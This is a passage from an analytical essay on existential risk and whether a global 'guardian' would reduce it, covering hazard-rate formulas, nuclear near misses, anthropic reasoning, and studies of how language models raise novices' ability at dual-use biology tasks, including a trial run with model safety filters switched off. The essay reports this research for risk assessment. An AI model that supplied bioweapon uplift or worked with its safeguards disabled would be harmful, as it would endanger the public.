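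Repeated devastation could do permanent damage. In the easy-nukes scenario, a recovering civilization would face the same danger each time it relearned how to make sheet glass and electricity. If no defence were possible, humanity might never get beyond that level, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether stronger policing and global governance would be good on balance. Under the argument, one dominant superpower would be enough, without a superintelligent guardian, if it could impose a solution in an emergency.

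Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before acting. States can take decades to negotiate an agreement, and adequate surveillance would take years to build. There might be only days of warning, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. This is a good argument for preparing early. But it supports building a guardian only if rushing to build one is less risky than being caught unprepared, and Bostrom doesn't estimate either risk.

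### A formula for type 1

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, does provide numbers for one kind of danger. Let E be the number of actors able to end civilization (unrelated to the establishment risk, e) and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and P is small, the hazard rate is a constant E × P per year, and half of all such civilizations will be gone after

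ln 2 / (E × P) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years.

To estimate E, the number of people able to end civilization, Sotos used biomedical publication records and found about 180,000 people who had published on genetic techniques. If each has a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time is about 390 years. At one in ten million it is 39 years, and at one in a billion it is 3,900. The chance of a civilization lasting 80 times its median is about one in 10²⁴. Sotos offers this as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations despite the many planets.

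Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already given a similar explanation without the formula: any species that can build rockets has computers, will soon use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will die when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Our failure to see other civilizations is weak evidence for this, since it has many other possible explanations. It also gives little support to the case for a guardian. If civilizations could reliably save themselves by setting one up, some should have survived, and we might expect to see them.

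If P is one in 100 million, this source alone gives a hazard rate m of 18% per century. A guardian with an establishment risk of 10% and a hazard rate of 0.01% per century would then break even in about 59 years. If P is one in ten billion, it would need about 6,200 years. Nobody can tell which value is closer to the truth. Even if all 180,000 authors had been able to end civilization for the past 20 years and none had done it, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a P above about one in 1.2 million.

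The value of E is also doubtful. Publishing on genetic techniques does not make someone able to end civilization, and perhaps nobody can today. If so, the current hazard is zero, and Sotos's figure for E is better read as a guess about a future in which a biologist's ordinary skills are enough.

The assumption of independence probably makes the result too pessimistic. If would-be destroyers always acted in groups of ten, they would make a tenth as many attempts, and the median would rise from 390 years to about 3,900. But groups may be more likely to succeed, and one attempt can inspire others. Bostrom expects that after one easy-nuke attack, the idea would be on everybody's mind.

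### What a guardian changes

A guardian could lower E by keeping dangerous tools away from people, or lower P by stopping them before they finish. It would also add one new actor, itself, with its own yearly probability of ending civilization. Call that q, and let k be the share of attempts by others that the guardian prevents. The hazard rate becomes

(1 − k) × E × P + q

which is an improvement if q is less than k × E × P. With Sotos's E, a P of one in 100 million and a guardian that stops 99% of attempts, q has to be below about one in 560 per year. The guardian could be 178,000 times as dangerous as the average geneticist and still make the world safer, because it neutralizes nearly 180,000 of them.

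This makes a guardian look easy to justify, but reaching the 0.01% per century assumed in earlier examples would be much harder. Even if q were zero, the guardian would have to stop all but one in 1,800 attempts every century, for as long as people could make them. Misjudging q also matters more than misjudging a few individuals when estimating P, because P is an average over a large population and there is only one guardian.

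In the formula, a guardian can only lower P. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, objects that repression adds people to the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She loses all faith in humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant part of the residual in a similar way. More surveillance could then produce more people who want to destroy civilization, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

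A novel cannot establish how large this effect is, and Ćirković gives no count of real cases. In the same book, another conspirator, an American billionaire, turns against humanity because of radical environmentalism. The effect matters most where enforcement misses many attempts. If a government stops half of all attempts but its methods double P, it has achieved nothing, while a guardian that stops 99% would have to raise P a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. A guardian also would not have to be repressive. The Ye Wenjie effect is more likely to undermine a state that watches everyone and still misses many plots than a superintelligence that people rarely notice.

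Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the size of the residual may matter less than Sotos's formula implies. If a new weapon lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it is roughly as likely to kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastating civilization could therefore take anywhere from one attacker to thousands. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old size and the new, so Bostrom estimates that it would cut type 1 risk by just 5 or 10%. By the same logic, doubling the residual would not add much risk. In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P doubles the median survival time. Much of the difference arises because Bostrom is estimating whether disaster strikes at all once the weapon exists, while Sotos is estimating how long it takes.

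### Has destruction become easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers. Many people in technology say there is such a trend, and it makes the hypothesis seem urgent, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing it for any of these. The post also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

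The nearest thing to such a series came from Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, whose findings Hanson added to the post. Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A reader of the post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.

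A weapon's price may be a poor guide to whether small groups can get it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) puts the cost of one type of American hydrogen bomb at only about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive power, including development, but the cost of the Manhattan Project at over $20 billion in today's money. Small groups have no nuclear weapons because the first one takes an enormous effort and because governments control the materials. A pathogen copies itself, so someone who made a small amount might not need an industry to produce more.

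Hanson's demand is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the danger is already growing. It is less effective against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a threshold that humanity may not have reached. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could set the whole landscape alight. The planet's records would show no rise in fire damage until someone learned enough chemistry to do this.

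We do not know whether Earth is like this. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that even in the semi-anarchic condition, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life and now takes both views seriously. Many positions lie between them, and m could still be substantial in a world with no black ball if its grey balls were dark enough.

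Ćirković thinks researchers should map which inventions lead to which, so that they could find the dangerous branches early and steer away from them. This would restrict freedom much less than universal surveillance. But a map of dangerous technologies would also be useful to the apocalyptic residual, and making it could itself reveal a dangerous technology, as it would have on Nielsen's planet, where the chemists drawing the map would have discovered fire. Hanson worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios, which can support less governance as well as more, are very hard to weigh against each other, and that existing institutions handle them especially badly.

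### AI and biological weapons

Since Hanson wrote, researchers have begun to measure whether AI gives ordinary people dangerous skills in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with access to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four tests that had expert results. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

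Laboratory work has shown a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit of AI at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

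Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the task, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. The AI models had given some of the bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

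So the null result from 2025 is a poor guide to current models, and a new trial might well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to it requires only basic laboratory skills. The control group offers some support for this, since about one novice in 15 finished the core tasks without AI. However, the novices had a fully equipped laboratory and were making a harmless virus. Designing a pathogen that could end civilization is a very different task, and no trial has tested it.

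In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). In one example, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The company said that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. In October Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, 2026, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*).

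In Sotos's terms, the trials are about E, and the Anthropic cases provide little evidence about P. The people in those cases were scientists, whom Sotos would probably have counted already, and applying for a grant to do risky research is not a sign of wanting to kill anyone. Companies can refuse such requests without a world authority, but a refusal protects people only if every other sufficiently capable model refuses too.

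E may soon grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on very rapid AI-driven progress, predicts that such progress will make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise and resources needed to make a bioweapon. In Sotos's model, if E started at 180,000 and doubled every ten years, with P still at one in 100 million, the median survival time would fall from 390 years to 48.

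## What does the nuclear age show about managing such dangers without a world authority?

Since 1949, rival states have held nuclear weapons with no higher authority able to disarm them. This is the longest that a multipolar civilization has lived with something that might destroy it, so it is the best empirical evidence about the hazard rate m.

### The record since Nagasaki

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Bostrom adds that, as far as anyone knows, no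 non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. About 9,745 are available for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. The total has fallen because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects this trend to reverse. The usable stockpile is already about 130 warheads larger than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country.

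### Treaties without an enforcer

The rivals made many arms control agreements, including a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a series of American–Soviet and American–Russian limits from 1972. The last of these limits, the New START treaty of 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

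For the first time in decades, the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia said it would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin complained about the delay (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

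On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals. China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

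Rival powers can therefore make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals without a world authority, but they can't bind their successors. The limits on American and Russian arsenals lasted about half a century, on and off. The comparison with a permanent guardian covers many centuries, so a multipolar civilization would have to keep renewing its agreements, even when its members distrust each other.

### Near misses

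Five of the best-documented incidents are these:

| Date | What happened | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo | By one account, the senior officer Vasily Arkhipov talked the captain out of firing |
| 9 November 1979 | A training scenario got into American warning computers and looked like a full Soviet attack | Officers checked other sensors, which showed nothing |
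| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles | Officers again found no support from other sensors |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on | The rocket flew away from Russia |

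It is hard to tell how close any of these incidents came to war. Witnesses disagree about what happened on the submarine. In 1983 Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they too might have doubted that a real attack would use only five missiles. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, without knowing about the submarine's torpedo.

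In an exchange quoted in the LessWrong discussion *nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef told Toby Ord that many near misses had each seemed to carry about a 25% chance of nuclear war, but that together these estimates made the lack of a war look very surprising. Ord agreed that this suggests the estimates are wrong. If the incidents were independent and each carried a 25% risk, the chance of getting through five without a war would be 24%, and through ten, under 6%. If we start with even odds between a risk of 25% per incident and a risk of 2.5%, ten incidents without a war shift the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. The incidents may also have had a common safeguard, such as officers' deep reluctance to start a nuclear war because of a machine's warning.

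### What 81 years without an event can prove

Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with any yearly chance of attack below about 3.7%. If the chance of an attack is p per year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/81, or 3.7%. Statisticians call this shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of years without an event the rule of three.

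Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after n years with no event it puts the chance for the next year at

1 / (n + 2) = 1/83 ≈ 1.2%.

The same assumptions give a 55% chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next hundred years. But these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low rates and halves the estimate for next year to 0.6%. Counting from 1949, when the United States first had a nuclear rival, makes little difference.

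The record rules out some very pessimistic views. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of 81 quiet years would be about one in 5,000. But the record is only weak evidence on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%, since the chance of 81 quiet years is 44% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now favour the lower risk by only about two to one.

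### From one bomb to extinction

These figures are for any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and most uses would not be existential catastrophes. Nor has there been a full-scale nuclear war, a nuclear collapse of civilization or a nuclear extinction, so Laplace's rule would give each of them the same 1.2% for next year. This would only make sense if every nuclear attack led to extinction. What matters for m is a product:

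chance of use × chance that use becomes full-scale war × chance that such a war causes collapse × chance that humanity never recovers

Each factor after the first is conditional on the one before it, and there is no historical data for any of these later factors. Extinction could also follow a war directly, without a long collapse in between.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates of such dangers. One method breaks an unprecedented event into steps. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman used it to estimate the chance of a full-scale nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He assumed that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at 6% per year and that a third of them do start one. He put the chance that the crisis leads to the use of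 a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02% and 0.5% per year, or roughly 2 to 40% per century.

The range is wide even though the model covers only one route to war. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly chose evidence to avoid looking alarmist, which may have made the result too low. Methods of this kind can also produce much larger errors. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

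Expert forecasts are an alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters in 2024 about a nuclear event that kills more than 10 million people. The tournament run by Karger and colleagues in 2022 had asked similar groups about worse outcomes. The median answers were:

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
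| Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The specialists put the chance of extinction at about a fifteenth of the chance of mass death, and the superforecasters put it at about a fiftieth. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century, counting unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

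If nuclear war were the only danger and Ord's estimate were right, even a guardian that posed no further risk once created would take about 10,500 years to offset a 10% risk from establishing it. At the specialists' estimated extinction rate, it would take about 1,500 years. So the nuclear danger alone is a poor reason to risk building a guardian, though it is a good reason for arms control.

### Does our survival hide the danger?

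If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years since Nagasaki. Any living observer will therefore find a past without such a war, however likely it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes historical records of deadly events misleading. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

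PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, survivors would infer a chance of 1/11 from their past, when the true chance was 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, but their argument is also an obviously appealing explanation of why the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

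Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow argument rests on a mistake. Suppose Jack belongs to the latest of many generations and knows that life on Earth has a 10% chance of surviving each supervolcanic eruption. He finds that there has been one eruption for every 11 generations. Because his ancestors all survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would usually produce, which suggests that the true rate is higher than 1/11 per generation. But the survival of so many generations is also evidence of a low rate, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so Jack should estimate the rate at about 1/11.

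To test this, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth from safety and would have seen a fatal eruption if there had been one. Jill knows the same facts about eruptions as Jack and should reach the same estimate. Jack also knows "I am Jack", but this has no bearing on volcanoes. Jack couldn't have seen a fatal eruption, but that makes no difference, since what we should believe depends on the evidence we have.

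Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about the Cold War in *Anthropics made easy?*. Survival is more likely if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so by Bayes' theorem, survival is evidence that it was safe. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked got this wrong.

The dispute is not quite settled, as Thomas admits that how to treat evidence about who one is remains controversial. Some philosophers reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers, so the number of people in each possible outcome matters. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a 2013 blog post, suggests that we oversample peaceful histories by the ratio of today's population to the population there would have been after a nuclear war. If a war would have halved today's population and had a 50% chance of happening, the error is a factor of 1.5 instead of 5.5. A reader of *nuclear war anthropics* guessed that after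 a war with a billion deaths, a tenth as many people would be interested in anthropic questions. Counting only those people brings the factor back to 5.5, but it is hard to see why the danger of a past war should depend on how many people later take up anthropic reasoning.

No version of the survivorship argument can explain why there have been no small nuclear attacks since 1945. A single bomb on a city, or a short exchange between two countries, would have left nearly everyone alive to remember it. If the near misses had been as dangerous as they looked, some of them should have ended in such an attack. The main weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short.

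### The authority that nobody built

At the start of the nuclear age, some people tried to put nuclear weapons under a world authority. Many Manhattan Project scientists favoured international control, though Bostrom notes that their views had little influence. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan under which an international agency would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

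The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying the weapons first and settling the controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side's order would have left the other exposed in the meantime, because the Soviets could not be sure that the Americans would ever disarm, and the Americans could not be sure that the Soviets would accept inspection once the bombs were gone. Baruch's plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. Anyone who proposes that rival powers hand their security to a guardian has to solve the same problem, and those powers would find it much harder to take back control from the guardian than from Baruch's agency.

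In the same year, Bertrand Russell argued for a world government led by the United States. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and pressuring it if it refused, even at the risk of war. He wanted this done while only the United States had the bomb. After the Soviet Union had the bomb too, he became a leading campaigner for disarmament.

The American monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Spies helped the Soviet project, but Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The United States did not try to impose its rule on the world in those four years. This is some evidence that a country with a large technological lead may choose not to dominate others, but it is only one case, and the lead was less decisive than it sounds. The United States had fewer than 50 bombs in 1947, while the Soviet army could have overrun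 much of Western Europe. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the leader could not have completed an attack before its rival caught up or struck back. A lead in superintelligent AI might remove that obstacle, and then restraint would depend entirely on the leader's motives.

### Deterrence or luck?

On one reading, rivalry has kept the nuclear peace. Each of the great powers can destroy an attacker even after being hit, so none has much to gain by attacking. Nuclear states have fought each other, but they have kept the fighting limited. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, though, and a moral taboo probably helped. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although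 neither opponent could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The other reading is that we have been lucky. Deterrence works on leaders who are deciding whether to attack, but most of the incidents in the table began with faulty machines or mistaken signals. Deterrence may make such incidents more dangerous, because governments that fear a surprise attack keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. SIPRI's researchers also doubt that leaders in the more authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate information in a crisis.

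Deterrence is a good explanation for the absence of deliberate attacks between great powers, since 77 years without one are hard to credit to luck alone. The rate of accidental war is much less certain. Officers caught the false alarms each time, which suggests that the safeguards are better than the frightening stories imply. But five or ten successes cannot show that the safeguards would work a thousand times, as they would need to if a multipolar civilization kept nuclear weapons for many centuries.

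### What carries over to other technologies

Much of the success in limiting nuclear weapons depended on the physical difficulty of making them. The plutonium or enriched uranium comes from large, conspicuous plants that inspectors can watch, and a treaty among a few dozen governments covers nearly everyone who could build a bomb. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" are frightening because they wouldn't require such plants. Engineered pathogens have no equivalent to these plants, since the equipment for making them also has ordinary uses. AI falls somewhere in between. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips, which governments could monitor, but the trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can run it with far fewer chips.

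Deterrence can work against new dangers only when opponents can be identified and have something to lose. It might restrain states armed with new weapons, as long as a first strike could not disarm the victim. It will not restrain the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they died with it. It also works badly when nobody can identify the attacker, as with a germ that spreads for weeks before doctors notice it.

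The number of actors matters even more. Since Nagasaki, the nine nuclear states have together held their weapons for about 500 state-years without using them. By the rule of three, this record is consistent with a yearly chance of use of up to 0.6% per state. If a weapon came within reach of the 180,000 people in Sotos's estimate, the average person's yearly chance of using it would have to be under about one in 18 million to keep the expected number of attacks below one per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the upper limit the nuclear record supports for states.

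## Could a world without a guardian become safe by itself?

Restraint among nine nuclear states offers little reassurance about a civilization where thousands of people could each cause a catastrophe. A multipolar civilization would need some other way to lower its hazard rate. People might become rich enough to pay for safety, defences might outpace weapons, AI might make treaties easier to verify, or humanity might spread to other planets. If the hazard rate fell fast enough, the risk a guardian prevented would never outweigh the risk of establishing it.

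### Buying safety with wealth

Some economists think that countries pollute more as they industrialize and less once they are rich, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that existential risk might follow the same path. In this model, the hazard rate depends on the world's total consumption, C, and its total safety spending, S:

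hazard rate = constant × C^a / S^b

Consumption raises the risk because it brings more emissions, more powerful AI and more biotechnology. Safety spending covers anything that lowers the risk, from secure laboratories to non-proliferation treaties. If consumption and safety spending both double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(a − b). So if society spends a constant share of its income on safety as it grows richer, the rate falls towards zero when b is larger than a, and grows without limit when a is larger.

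But the share may change. As people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their welfare and they have a better life to lose, so they move money into safety even if they care little about distant generations. If a is only moderately larger than b, the hazard rate rises for a while and then falls, a pattern called the existential-risk Kuznets curve. If a is much larger and returns to research diminish quickly, catastrophe is inevitable whatever people spend.

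In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad counts this argument among the best for the time of perils, but doubts that consumption drives the risk. Most people who think existential risk is high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, and those dangers grow with technology. Society also can't always make itself safer by moving more workers into safety. With today's technology, no amount of labour would stop a large asteroid, and a technique for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

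Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, changed the model so that technology raises the risk directly. Society chooses what fraction x of its potential consumption to keep, and gives up the rest by paying for precautions or banning dangerous processes. With technology at level A,

hazard rate = constant × A^a × x^b

As long as b exceeds a, people can keep their consumption steady and use all further growth to reduce the risk. Under the best policy, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if a 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of additional consumption by more than 1%. Several macroeconomic studies support that condition.

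Trammell and Aschenbrenner run an illustrative simulation that starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% per year, the Stern Review's figure. The rate peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 2024 onward is about 65%. The remaining 35% risk is large enough that a guardian could lower total risk. A guardian with an establishment risk of 10% and almost no risk afterwards would have the lower cumulative risk within about 80 years.

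The decline also requires people to give up consumption. Two centuries after the peak, people in the simulation consume less than a tenth of what their technology would allow, although they still get a little richer every year.

The simulation assumes that someone chooses the best policy for the whole world. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country pays for its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and would rather leave them to others. Short election cycles and cognitive biases make this problem worse.

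The formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that 20 equal powers each decide how much to spend on safety, considering only their own people. Each then pays the full cost of its precautions for a twentieth of the benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, the hazard rate would keep rising for about another century, to around 1.6% per year, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to 2 or 3%. Thorstad argues that uniting the world's countries would make existential risk at most about 20 times as important to its rulers, which he considers far too little to end the time of perils. In this example, though, a factor of 20 accounts for the entire fall in the chance of survival. A treaty that shared the cost of precautions could achieve the same improvement as uniting the powers, without a guardian.

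Sharing costs might not be enough if the powers fear each other. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman points out that fear of conquest can lead governments to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich their people are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also note that a lack of coordination could keep the curve from turning down. The model has no arms races, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting a guardian.

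If existing technologies are already dangerous, a multipolar civilization that stopped inventing things would keep its hazard rate constant above zero, making catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

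Stopping looks better if the danger lies in making new discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, where each discovery is a draw. If each draw carries a fixed risk, the speed of drawing doesn't change the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from further draws. Growth is a weak remedy in any case, since a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival in the simulation by only about 0.7 percentage points.

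### Making defence easier than attack

Shulman expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long, for seven reasons quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would stop biological attacks, and advanced technology would let neutral countries live through a nuclear winter. If local factories could make most goods, survivors could rebuild their supply chains. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, space colonies would survive local disasters, and advanced technology would make it possible to keep good policies in place.

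Defence against biological attacks can work even against the apocalyptic residual, whom nobody can deter. Suppose each person with a new disease would infect ten others. If air filters, protective equipment and germicidal lamps prevent more than 90% of those infections, each patient infects fewer than one person on average and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to find the attacker or even identify the germ. In Sotos's terms, there are as many would-be destroyers as before, but each is much less likely to succeed. But the equipment has to be in place nearly everywhere before the attack, and a skilled attacker would look for a germ that gets past it.

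Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop such technologies deliberately. His programme, *d/acc* (2025), aims to favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin argues that decentralized and democratic politics does best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. If he is right, a multipolar civilization that neglects defence may end up with a singleton anyway, one that nobody designed to protect humanity.

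Nobody in a world without a guardian controls the order in which technologies are invented. Buterin can persuade some researchers to work on defence, but a government that wants a weapon will keep funding it. Success in one field also doesn't make up for failure in another, since flawless software would not stop a plague.

A partial shift towards defence might even do harm. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other. If attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. That last result would not apply to weapons that could kill everyone,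 because even a short war might cause human extinction.

The balance also depends on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each find a share s independently, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers can then use

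100 × s × (1 − s)

flaws on average. This comes to 9 when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 when each finds half, and 1 when each finds 99%. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this pattern may help to explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up what people can already do. AI that searches for flaws might therefore make software less safe for some years and then much safer. But even one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker, and programmers keep adding new ones.

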